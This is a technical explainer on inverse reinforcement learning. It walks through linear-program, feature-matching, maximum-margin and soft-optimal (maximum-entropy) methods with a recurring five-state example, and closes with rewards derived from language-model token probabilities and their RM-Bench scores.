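Ng and Russell tested the finite version on a 5 by 5 grid. According to Shaz-5's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public re-implementation, the agent starts in the lower-left square and tries to reach the upper-right square, which is absorbing. It can move in the four compass directions, but with a 30% chance it moves in a random direction instead. The algorithm receives the policy and the dynamics and has to recover the reward. Only one square carries a reward, and raising $\lambda$ made the estimated reward simpler, as Jordan Alexander notes in *Learning from humans*, an introductory article in The Gradient. In Shaz-5's own run, the reward recovered from a trained agent's policy closely approximated the true one.

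Ng and Russell tested the version with features on the mountain-car task, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous. The true reward is $-1$ per step until the car reaches the goal, without discounting. This reward is constant throughout the episode, but it isn't degenerate, because the car can stop the penalties by reaching the goal. The candidate rewards were weighted sums of 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position. According to Shaz-5, the resulting reward captured the structure of the true one.

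These experiments show that the method can work, but they are easy cases for it. A reward in a single square is about as sparse as possible, so a penalty that favours sparse rewards pushes the estimate towards it. In mountain car, the features and the true reward both depend only on position. The accounts of both experiments describe the match between the estimated and true rewards in words and do not measure it.

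Zhu and colleagues do measure it, on a 16 by 16 grid where the agent can also stay put and has a 10% chance of moving at random. With $\lambda$ at 2 and the rewards bounded by 100, the recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward. Cosine similarity is 1 when two rewards differ only by a positive factor, and Zhu and colleagues expect it to be about 0 for a random reward. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the expert's action in 94% of the states. The program requires the expert's action to be optimal in every state, so in the remaining 6% two actions were presumably tied under the recovered reward and the planner chose the other one. The computation took 1.65 seconds.

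Ties are possible because the program maximises the total margin, which can be large even when the margin in some states is zero. In the five-state example, a tie occurs if the user knows that rewards cannot be negative and so restricts them to the range from 0 to 1. For $\lambda$ between 1 and 10, the solution gives B a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0. This reward explains why the expert goes left at A, but it makes D and E equally good choices at C.

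This becomes a bigger problem when the user has to estimate the dynamics, because a tie under the estimated dynamics can turn into a wrong preference under the real ones. Komanduru and Honorio propose a program that instead minimises the sum of the absolute rewards while requiring the expert's action to beat every other action by at least 1 in every state. In the five-state example, this gives 0.1 in B, $-0.1$ in E and 0 elsewhere, which is a tenth of Ng and Russell's solution for $\lambda$ between 1 and 10.

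The two programs gave different results on randomly generated environments. Komanduru and Honorio created thirty environments with 5 states and 5 actions and thirty with 7 of each, using a discount factor of 0.1. They estimated the dynamics from samples, ran both programs on the same estimates, and checked whether the expert's policy was optimal under the recovered reward and the true dynamics. Given enough samples, their own program succeeded in almost every trial, while Ng and Russell's succeeded far less often. The environments were demanding because, if the absolute rewards sum to 1, the margin available in every state at once was only about 0.003, whereas in the five-state example it is 5. The result still suggests that someone with estimated dynamics should require a minimum margin in each state, or at least test the recovered reward under slightly different dynamics.

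### Why the largest margin need not belong to the true reward

Assuming that the expert is optimal does not imply that its reward has a large margin. An optimal expert follows a policy that is slightly better than the alternatives just as consistently as one that is far better. Ng and Russell themselves call their selection criteria heuristics in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Komanduru and Honorio describe them as choices made to give the program a unique solution.

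In the five-state example, the true reward does not have the largest margin. Its total is 10.5 on its original range of 0 to 1. Stretching the range to $-1$ to 1 for a fairer comparison raises the total to 21 and leaves all the reward's preferences unchanged. The program's solution without a penalty still reaches 22, by raising the reward in D to match the reward in B.

The program's output also stays the same when the true reward changes but the policy does not, such as when the reward in D rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, so the selection rule determines which of the rewards that make the policy optimal the program returns.

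One such question is the earlier choice at C between D for certain and a gamble on B or E. D is better under the solution for $\lambda$ below 1, but the gamble is better under the solution for $\lambda$ between 1 and 10, so the user's choice of penalty determines the prediction. When rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rewards in the solution for the larger penalty happen to equal the true rewards in B, D and E, but they would be the same if the true reward in D were 0.8.

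Details of the environment unrelated to the expert's goals can also change the answer. Suppose that A has a second button that also leads to B. The next-best action at A is now as good as the expert's, so the margin there is zero under every feasible reward, and A no longer affects the objective. (Komanduru and Honorio exclude such duplicate actions by assumption.) The program then maximises only the margin at C. For a small positive $\lambda$, the solution is 0.9 in B, 1 in D, $-1$ in E and 0 elsewhere. Under this reward, B and C are both worth 9, so going right at A is as good as going left. The redundant button has removed the preference for B over the route to D, although the expert's goals and behaviour have not changed. A user can avoid this problem by merging actions with identical effects before running the program. Actions with almost identical effects are harder to deal with, because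 the margin between them is close to zero under any bounded reward, so the state again has almost no influence on the result.

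## Optimal expert, only trajectories available: comparison with generated policies

A learner that has only trajectories cannot write down the inequalities of the linear program, because they require the expert's action in every state. It can still work out how much the expert earns from its starting states under any candidate reward, and compare that with what other policies would earn. An optimal expert earns at least as much as any of them. Algorithms of this kind generate rival policies one at a time and look for a reward under which the expert does better than the rivals. Their inputs are:

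- a set of the expert's trajectories
- features for the reward
- the distribution of start states, so that the rivals start where the expert did
- a planner or simulator that can find the best policy for any candidate reward and run it
- the discount factor and a limit on the size of the weights

The dynamics no longer appear in the program that chooses the reward, but the planner still depends on them. Parr (2024) assumes in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* that the learner knows the dynamics and the discount factor well enough to solve the problem once it has a reward. An algorithm that uses trajectories in place of the expert's policy therefore still needs knowledge of the environment.

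### Ng and Russell's third algorithm

The third algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, as the second one does. The Gradient sets out its steps:

1. Estimate the expert's value. For each feature, add up its discounted values along every trajectory and average the totals. These averages give the expert's estimated value under any weights, so the learner has to process the recordings only once.
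2. Pick a random policy, run it from the same start states and compute the same averages for it. This policy is the first on the list of rivals.
3. Choose weights between −1 and 1 that maximise the expert's value minus the rival's, summed over all the rivals on the list. Negative differences count double, as in the second algorithm, and the problem is again a linear program.
4. Find the best policy under the new reward, run it, and add it to the list.
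5. Go back to step 3, and stop after a large number of rounds.

(The Gradient's account has the learner observing the expert's rewards too. The algorithm does not use them, and if it had them there would be little left to infer.)

Step 4 finds the policy that earns the most under the current reward. If the expert is not optimal under that reward, the new policy earns more than the expert, and the learner has to account for this when choosing the next weights. If the new policy earns no more than the expert, no other policy does either, and the reward is consistent with the recordings. Parr describes the same idea in later work as constraint generation. Each policy gives one constraint, and the learner adds only the constraints that the current reward violates.

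Every round involves solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Parr considered the algorithm not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

Ng and Russell tested the algorithm on a continuous version of their 5 by 5 grid. According to Shaz-5, the state is a point in a 1 by 1 square, and each action moves the agent 0.2 in one of the four compass directions, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in a 0.2 by 0.2 square in one corner and 0 everywhere else. The corner is not absorbing, so the agent must keep choosing actions that hold it there. The candidate rewards were weighted sums of two-dimensional bell-shaped functions, and Shaz-5 describes the solutions as reasonable. The noise helps the learner in this task because it pushes the expert into states the expert would otherwise avoid.

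### The five-state example and the closed road

The five-state example has no such noise. Give each state its own feature, so that the weights are simply the rewards of the five states, each between −1 and 1. The expert's trajectory A, B, B, B and so on has a return of $R_A+9R_B$. Suppose that the first random policy goes right at A and then to D, which has a return of $R_A+0.9R_C+8.1R_D$. The program then maximises the difference:

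$$9R_B-0.9R_C-8.1R_D$$

The solution assigns a reward of 1 to B and −1 to both C and D. The rewards in A and E do not affect the difference, so we can set both to 0. Under this reward, going left at A has a value of 9, while going right and then to E has a value of −0.9, so the expert's trajectory is optimal. The best policy therefore also goes left at A. Its value equals the expert's under every reward, so adding it to the list does not change the solution in later rounds.

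This reward fits the recordings perfectly, but it ranks D below E, the reverse of the true order. If someone closes the road to B, an agent with this reward goes to E instead of D and loses 4.05 of true value. The altered reward with 0.8 in E led to the same mistake. The reward from the linear program for a known policy ranks D above E for every penalty below the critical value, so an agent with that reward would have gone to D.

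The wrong ranking comes from the random policy in step 2. D has a low reward because the first rival happened to go there. A different first rival gives a different answer:

| Rivals on the list | B | C | D | E | Choice at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, then D | 1 | −1 | −1 | free | E |
| right, then E | 1 | −1 | free | −1 | D |
| both of these | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | tie |
| left | free | free | free | free | undetermined |

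A rival that goes right and then to E produces the correct ranking only by luck. With both rivals on the list, D and E tie, which best reflects what can be learned about them from the trajectory. If the first rival goes left, it earns the same as the expert under every reward, so even a constant reward is a solution. The learner then makes no progress unless the planner happens to return a policy that goes right.

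Recordings that start at C correct the ranking. Suppose that half of the expert's trajectories start at A and half at C, and that the first rival again goes right and then to D. It makes the same choice as the expert at C, so the difference in average returns comes only from the trajectories that start at A, and the first solution is the same as before. But the best policy under that reward now goes from C to E, and it earns 4.5 more than the expert on average. Once this policy is on the list, the program maximises the sum of two differences:

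$$(4.5R_B-0.45R_C-4.05R_D)+(4.5R_D-4.5R_E)$$

The solution is a reward of 1 in B and D and −1 in C and E. The linear program for a known policy gives the same reward with a small penalty, and the expert's policy is optimal under this reward in every state.

### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change the aim from recovering the expert's unknown reward to performing as well as the expert under that reward. They assume that the true reward is $R^*(s)=w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a vector of $k$ features between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights in $w^*$ sum to at most 1. The expert must be trying to maximise this reward but need not succeed.

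The feature expectations of a policy are its expected discounted feature totals:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\middle|\,\pi\right]$$

These are the quantities that Ng and Russell's algorithm estimates in its first step. The value of a policy from the start states is $w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are. If they are merely close, so are the values:

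$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)-w^*\cdot\mu_E|\ \le\ \|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2$$

Here $\mu_E$ is the expert's feature expectations. The length of $w^*$ is at most 1, so a policy whose feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of $\mu_E$ earns within $\epsilon$ of what the expert earns. This holds even if the learner does not know $w^*$.

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng also alternate between choosing weights and planning. Their max-margin method chooses the weights that solve

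$$\max_{t,\,w}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_E\ \ge\ w\cdot\mu(\pi_j)+t\ \text{ for every generated }\pi_j,\quad \|w\|_2\le 1$$

This program maximises the smallest difference, whereas Ng and Russell's maximises the sum of the differences, so that a large difference for one generated policy can make up for a small one for another. The limit on the length of $w$ also makes this a quadratic program rather than a linear one. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, solves the same problem to separate two groups of points, which here are the expert's feature expectations and those of the generated policies.

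The algorithm stops when the margin $t$ falls to $\epsilon$ or below. Then, for any weights of length at most 1, at least one policy on the list earns at most $\epsilon$ less than the expert. Which policy does so depends on the true weights, so a person can inspect the policies and choose. Alternatively, the learner can find the weighted average of the listed policies' feature expectations that lies closest to $\mu_E$. Before each run, it picks one policy at random, using the averaging weights as probabilities, and follows it to the end. This requires at most $k+1$ policies.

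A mixture of policies can match the expert on average without ever behaving like it. Suppose a driver spends half of every journey in the left lane and half in the right. A mixture that picks one lane at random at the start and stays there spends roughly the same expected time in each lane, but no single journey looks like the driver's. If the driver cares about changing lanes, the reward needs a feature for it. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that several non-random policies can also share the same feature expectations. Maximum entropy methods address this ambiguity.

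The projection method avoids the quadratic program. It keeps a single point $\bar\mu$, which starts at the feature expectations of the first policy, and uses $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$ as the weights. After the planner finds the best policy for these weights, the method moves $\bar\mu$ to the point closest to $\mu_E$ on the line between the old $\bar\mu$ and the new policy's feature expectations. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) identifies this as a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, which minimises a function over a convex region by solving a series of linear problems, each of which is a planning problem here.

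### A guarantee on performance but not on the reward

In the five-state example, the expert's feature expectations from A are (1, 9, 0, 0, 0), and the policy that goes right and then to D has feature expectations (1, 0, 0.9, 8.1, 0). When the expert is compared with only that policy, the max-margin weights are about 0.74 for B, −0.07 for C and −0.67 for D, with 0 for A and E. The best policy under these weights goes left at A, so its feature expectations equal the expert's and the algorithm stops.

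The new policy earns 9 from A under the true reward, as the expert does, so the guarantee holds exactly. But the weights again rank D below E, and the policy would go from C to E. If the road to B closes, neither the learned reward nor the learned policy leads to D. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to the environment and start states in which the learner matched the expert, and closing the road changes the environment.

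Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward. This is easiest to see in the projection method, where the weights are the remaining difference between the expert's feature expectations and the learner's. A positive weight means that the expert has more of a feature than the learner has achieved so far. As the learner improves, the weights shrink towards zero, which is a degenerate reward. The weights from the last round are therefore unreliable as a reward to use elsewhere.

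Sampling error causes a related problem. The estimate of $\mu_E$ comes from finitely many recordings, so there may be no policy that matches it, as Abbeel and Ng note. The distance then cannot fall to zero, and the weights in late rounds point from the nearest achievable value towards the estimate, so they partly reflect chance variation in the recordings.

The guarantee on performance also depends on how the user scales the features. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that the guarantee holds only if the scaling matches the true one. If a user records a feature in units that make it 100 times smaller, the expert and the environment stay the same, but the feature's true weight becomes 100 times larger and may no longer satisfy the limit on $w^*$. A mismatch in that feature that the algorithm treats as negligible can then lower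 performance by up to 100 times as much as the guarantee allows.

Missing features are less of a problem. If some weighted sum of the features is within ε of the true reward in every state, the additional loss in performance is at most proportional to ε.

### How many rounds and recordings it takes

Constraint generation generally comes with no guarantee that it will finish quickly, as Parr points out. Abbeel and Ng prove that both of their methods stop after at most

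$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The proof shows that each new policy reduces the distance to the expert by at least a fixed factor while the distance is above $\epsilon$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) notes that the Frank–Wolfe analysis removes the logarithm for the projection method. The proofs assume that the planner returns an optimal policy. Abbeel and Ng write that approximate planners pose no special difficulty, and *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) restates the algorithm for policies that are only nearly optimal.

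For the final policy to earn within $\epsilon$ of the expert with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories. The largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ is the permitted error as a share of that maximum. With a share of 10% and $\delta$ at 0.05, the bound is about 5,300 trajectories for 5 features and about 100,000 for 64. Neither the number of states nor the complexity of the expert's policy affects it, as slides from a University of Toronto course emphasise. This is the main advantage over copying the expert state by state, which requires data from every state that matters.

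The bound covers the worst case, and real problems can need far fewer recordings. In the five-state example, one trajectory gives the expert's feature expectations exactly, because nothing in the example is random. Recordings also have to end, and cutting them off after $\log_\gamma(\epsilon(1-\gamma))$ steps adds an error of at most $\epsilon$. For example, 44 steps are enough when the discount factor is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

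### The grid and driving experiments

Abbeel and Ng's first test used a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 square regions, with one feature per region. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward, and each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. When the learner was given the expert's exact feature expectations, the max-margin and projection methods approached them at similar speeds over 30 rounds, with the projection method slightly ahead.

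Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of expert trajectories from 1 to 100,000 and compared their algorithm with three simple ways of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any state where the expert had been observed, and otherwise moved at random. The second always took the expert's most frequent action in the current region, and the third chose actions at random with the expert's frequencies in that region. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's performance with only a few trajectories, far fewer than the first method needed. The two region-based methods never reached the expert's performance. When the algorithm was given the regions that had a non-zero reward, it needed even fewer trajectories.

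The comparison favours the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm in two ways. The algorithm had an exact planner and full knowledge of the dynamics, and the copying methods used neither. Its reported score was that of the best policy on its final list, and identifying that policy requires the true reward or a person's judgement. The result shows how few demonstrations a learner needs if it already knows the environment well.

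The second test was a simulated highway on which the learner's car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others. It could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, such as avoiding collisions, hitting as many cars as possible, and staying in the middle lane regardless of traffic. The 15 features described the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. After 30 rounds, the researchers chose a policy by inspection.

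Abbeel and Ng report that the learned policies qualitatively reproduced every style. For the aggressive style, which aimed for collisions, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the driver and 0.133 for the learned policy, but the policy spent 58% of its time in the right lane and the driver 47%. The weights mostly made sense too. Collisions had a weight of −0.08 for the careful style, 0.23 for the aggressive one and 0.01 for the driver who ignored other cars. This is only evidence that the weights were plausible, because there was no true reward to compare them with, and Abbeel and Ng note that their theory gives no guarantees about them.

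### Maximum margin planning

A learner that compares the expert with every policy at once does not depend on which rival came first. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, do this with a margin that grows with how different a rival is from the expert. They measure the difference with a loss $L(\pi)$, for instance the number of states a policy visits that the teacher did not. For a single demonstration, the weights must satisfy

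$$w\cdot\mu_E+\zeta\ \ge\ w\cdot\mu(\pi)+L(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

The slack variable $\zeta\ge0$ allows these conditions to be violated. The program minimises $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ plus a penalty on the slack, subject to the relaxed conditions. With all weights at zero, $\zeta$ would have to equal the largest loss of any policy, so this degenerate reward receives the full penalty.

Scaling the margin matters because many policies differ only slightly from the expert's. With a fixed margin, a path that deviates from the expert's by one map cell would have to score below it by the same margin as a path through a building. In the five-state example, a fixed margin over every other policy is impossible, because the policy that differs from the expert's only at C always ties with it. If each step in C, D or E adds a discounted loss of 1, this policy has a loss of 0 and needs no margin.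 The two policies that go right each have a loss of 9.

If the penalty on slack is high enough to prevent violations, the weights are about 0.71 for B, −0.07 for C and −0.32 for both D and E. The solution is unique, so D and E are no longer ranked arbitrarily. But they are still tied, so an agent that finds the road to B closed has no reason to choose D.

To check the condition without listing every policy, the learner adds the loss to the current reward and runs the planner once, which returns the policy that violates the condition most or shows that none does. The loss makes departures from the demonstration more attractive, so if the expert still scores highest, it has the required margin. Otherwise, the learner shifts the weights towards the features of the demonstration and away from those of the policy it found, shrinks the weights slightly, and repeats. Any fast planner will do. Ratliff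 and colleagues used A*, a shortest-path search algorithm, and had to restrict the weights because A* requires every step to have a positive cost.

In a test of route planning for outdoor robots, the method learned from a satellite image and a single example path either to follow roads or to stay hidden among trees, depending on the example. It showed the same behavior in a different part of the map. In a second test, using laser measurements from a helicopter, the learned paths kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass, even where they differed from the teacher's.

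A classifier that learned the next move directly from the same examples was right 70% to 85% of the time but produced poor paths. If errors are independent, even 85% accuracy gives only about a 4% chance of getting 20 moves in a row right. Costs set by hand-labelling regions of the map also led to worse paths than the learned costs did, although the labels gave the learner much more explicit information. Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, later extended the method to learn new features as well as weights.

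Ratliff and colleagues aim to find a reward that makes a planner behave like the teacher. They do not claim to recover the teacher's actual reward, and the one they find depends partly on the loss, which the user chooses. They think feature matching rests on a stronger assumption, because a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations performs nearly as well as the expert under every weighted sum of the features.

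The method can also combine demonstrations from several environments, each with its own start and goal. In the five-state example, we can add one demonstration in which the road to B is closed and the expert goes right and then to D. With the same kind of loss, this adds the condition that D's reward must be at least 1 higher than E's. The weights become about 1.02 for B, −0.10 for C, 0.04 for D and −0.96 for E, so the agent now chooses D when it cannot reach B.

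## Randomising expert, policy known: reading the reward off the action probabilities

An optimal expert's choice reveals which action is best but not how much better it is than the others. A soft-optimal expert takes worse actions less often, so its action probabilities also show how much better one action is than another. A learner that knows these probabilities in every state can compute a reward from a formula, without a linear program or a planner.

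Suppose a new expert in the five-state example goes left at A 90% of the time and right 10%. At C it goes to D 75% of the time and to E 25%. The reward is now $r(s,a)$, with seven unknown values. Besides the probabilities, the learner needs the dynamics, the discount factor and the expert's temperature $\lambda$, which sets how much the expert randomises.

### The soft Bellman equations

A soft-optimal expert behaves as if it earned a bonus for keeping its choices random. At each step it collects the reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its action probabilities, which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Its values satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

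$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

$$\pi(a|s)=\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda\big)$$

For an optimal expert, $V(s)$ would be the largest $Q(s,a)$. The second equation replaces this maximum with a smoothed version, which exceeds it by at most $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the difference disappears and the expert becomes optimal.

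Economists use an equivalent model called dynamic discrete choice. Their agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random amount that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that the two models give identical action probabilities if the hidden amounts follow a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the expert randomises on purpose or responds to circumstances missing from the data.

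Now set $\lambda$ to 1, take the logarithm of the third equation and substitute the first into it. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy and the value function:

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

The learner does not know $V$. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any function $\nu$ of the state can take its place:

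$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+\nu(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\nu(s')$$

To check this, suppose an agent has this reward and its value function is $\nu$. The first soft Bellman equation then gives $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+\nu(s)$. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the second equation gives $V(s)=\nu(s)$, and the third gives the expert's policy. The equations have only one solution for a given reward, so an agent with this reward follows the expert's policy.

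Conversely, any reward under which the expert is soft-optimal has a value function, and using that function as $\nu$ recovers the reward. The formula therefore describes every reward that fits. Equations replace the linear program's inequalities, so there is nothing to search for. No planner is needed either, because $\nu$ is already the value function of the resulting reward.

### What the probabilities determine

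The logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their action values. At A the odds of left over right are 9 to 1, so the values differ by 2.197. At C the odds of D over E are 3 to 1, so the values differ by 1.099, and the expert's preference is exactly half as strong as at A. A learner given an optimal expert's policy would know only that both differences are at least zero.

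The probabilities still leave one free number per state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but only $n(k-1)$ of the probabilities are independent, because they sum to 1 in every state. The example has seven rewards and two independent probabilities, so five numbers remain free, one value of $\nu$ for each state. Here are three choices of $\nu$ and the rewards they give:

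| $\nu$ in A, B, C, D, E | Left at A | Right at A | C to D | C to E | Stay in B | Stay in D | Stay in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.288 | −1.386 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | −0.105 | −3.203 | 0.712 | −0.386 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.550, 3.828, 1.386, 1.221, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.383 | 0.122 | 0 |

All three rows produce the same policy. Raising $\nu$ in C by 1 adds 1 to the reward of both actions there, so the choice between them stays the same. It also subtracts 0.9 from the reward for going right at A, which cancels the higher value of C. Any two rows differ by potential shaping, which is the only reward change that leaves the policy the same for a soft-optimal expert in a known environment.

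Scaling the rewards now changes the policy, because a soft-optimal expert is more decisive when its rewards are larger. Doubling the rewards in the first row raises the probability of going left at A from 90% to about 99%, and of choosing D at C from 75% to 90%.

The rewards in these rows lead to different predictions when the environment changes. Suppose going left at A now leads to E. An agent with the third reward goes left only 22% of the time, because it values only B and D. An agent with the first reward still goes left 90% of the time. Its reward is $\log\pi(a|s)$, which makes every state worth zero whatever the dynamics, so it repeats the expert's probabilities in any environment. This reward is easy to compute and doesn't require the dynamics, but it only copies the policy.

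### A constant reward can fail the test

Under a constant reward, every policy is optimal but only one is soft-optimal. If every action earns $c$, then B, D and E are each worth $10c$. C is worth $10c+\log 2$, because the agent also earns the entropy bonus for an even choice between D and E. Going right at A is therefore worth $0.9\log 2$, or about 0.62, more than going left. The soft-optimal agent goes left at A 35% of the time and chooses D at C 50% of the time.

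No constant reward is consistent with the expert's probabilities of 90% and 75%. This holds at any temperature, because the temperature multiplies the entropy bonus and then cancels when the agent turns values into probabilities.

An expert whose probabilities really were 35% and 50% might have no preferences. But shaping a constant reward gives non-constant rewards that fit this expert equally well, so the probabilities can rule out a constant reward but cannot confirm one.

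### What removes the remaining freedom

One option is to know the reward of one action in each state. Economists call this an anchor action. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, for example, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the cost of a new engine is part of the model's specification. If the anchor action $a_s$ has a reward of 0, the formula becomes an equation for $\nu$ alone:

$$\nu(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a_s)\,\nu(s')-\log\pi(a_s|s)$$

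This has exactly one solution, which fixes the rest of the reward. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, since it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is true of behaviour in the original environment, but in a changed environment different choices of $\nu$ lead to different behaviour, so a false anchor can produce false predictions. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses an absorbing state in a similar way. It assumes that state has value zero, adjusts its learned values to match, and computes the reward as $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

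Restricting the reward to the form $R(s)$ also helps, as in the third row of the table. At C, the 3-to-1 odds then fix the difference between the rewards in D and E at 0.122, whereas an optimal expert's choice would show only that D's reward is at least as high as E's. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. When the dynamics are deterministic, the reward is known up to a constant only if links connect all the states, directly or through a chain. In the example, the only links are between B and C and between D and E. The reward in A is therefore undetermined, and a higher reward in C can offset a higher one in B.

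Observing behaviour under the same reward but two different discount factors can also separate immediate rewards from future ones. Suppose the expert in the example had a discount factor of 0, so that only the current step mattered. With the first reward in the table, it would still go left at A 90% of the time, but with the third it would choose each action equally often at A and at C, because every action there has an immediate reward of 0.

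Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sets of dynamics, determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough. They differ enough when a system of linear equations, with one equation for each state-action pair and the two value functions as unknowns, has only constant solutions. The five-state example has seven state-action pairs and ten unknown values, so it cannot meet this condition and would need at least three environments. If the condition holds but the two environments are very similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities or dynamics can cause large errors in the reward.

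A deadline can provide the same information within one environment. An expert with one step left considers only the immediate reward and any final payoff, while one with ten steps left also considers later rewards. If the reward does not change over time and the final payoff is known, comparing the policy at different times can identify the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues require that the expert could be in any state just before the deadline, and that different action sequences lead to sufficiently varied visits to the states.

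When the reward does change over time, $\nu$ is free at every time step as well as in every state. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, propose two ways to choose among the resulting rewards. The first selects a reward that changes as few times as possible. A greedy algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy, then starting a new one. It finds this minimum number of changes in polynomial time.

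The second method looks for a reward built from as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance. This means minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard, so Shehab and colleagues solve a convex approximation instead. Both methods add an assumption, whereas a second environment adds evidence. If an expert's goals change often, a reward with fewer changes may also explain its actions, and the first method would then return the wrong reward.

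### Rewards from a language model's probabilities

A language model is an unusual expert because anyone with access to it can read its whole policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). In every state, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The dynamics are also known, because adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text.

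Researchers do not always use this access. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats a language model as an expert but infers its reward from sampled outputs with a maximum-margin method, so its approach is trajectory-based. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) showed that inverse soft Q-learning, an existing IRL method, amounts to ordinary next-token training with an added term that relates successive steps.

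Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, compute a reward from a trained model without further training. A language model first gives each token a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities by the same exponential rule that a soft-optimal expert applies to its action values. They therefore treat the logits as $Q$, take $V$ from the second soft Bellman equation, and compute

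$$\hat r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s')=\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-V(s')$$

with no discounting and a temperature of 1. They prove that the logits solve an offline IRL problem whose objective is the same as that of next-token training. The expert in this problem is whoever wrote the training text, and the model's probabilities serve as an estimate of the writers' policy.

But the logits are only one of many solutions. Adding the same number to every logit in a state changes $V$ in that state but not the probabilities or the training objective. Next-token training thus leaves $\nu$ undetermined, as the general theory predicts. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the logits are inherently the soft action values because the two problems have the same set of optimal solutions, but that set includes every version of the logits shifted in this way.

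For a complete response the values in between cancel. If the value at the end is zero, the total reward is

$$\sum_t\hat r(s_t,a_t)=\log\pi(\text{response}\,|\,\text{prompt})+V(\text{prompt})$$

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so ranking them by total reward gives the same order as ranking them by their probability under the model. Responses common in the training data will tend to score higher, as Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge, but these responses are not necessarily good.

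The probabilities determine how the responses' total rewards compare, but not how each total is divided among the tokens. Each token leads to a text that no other sequence of tokens produces, so $\nu$ can take a separate value after every token. With a suitable $\nu$, the tokens before the last can have any rewards, as long as the last token's reward makes up the correct total.

### How well these rewards work

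Li, Xu and colleagues tested their reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to identify the better of two responses. They took the probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. The generative verifier in the table asks the same model whether a response is good and uses the probability of "yes". The last two rows are reward models trained on preference data, and all figures are percentages:

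| Reward | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From token probabilities | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

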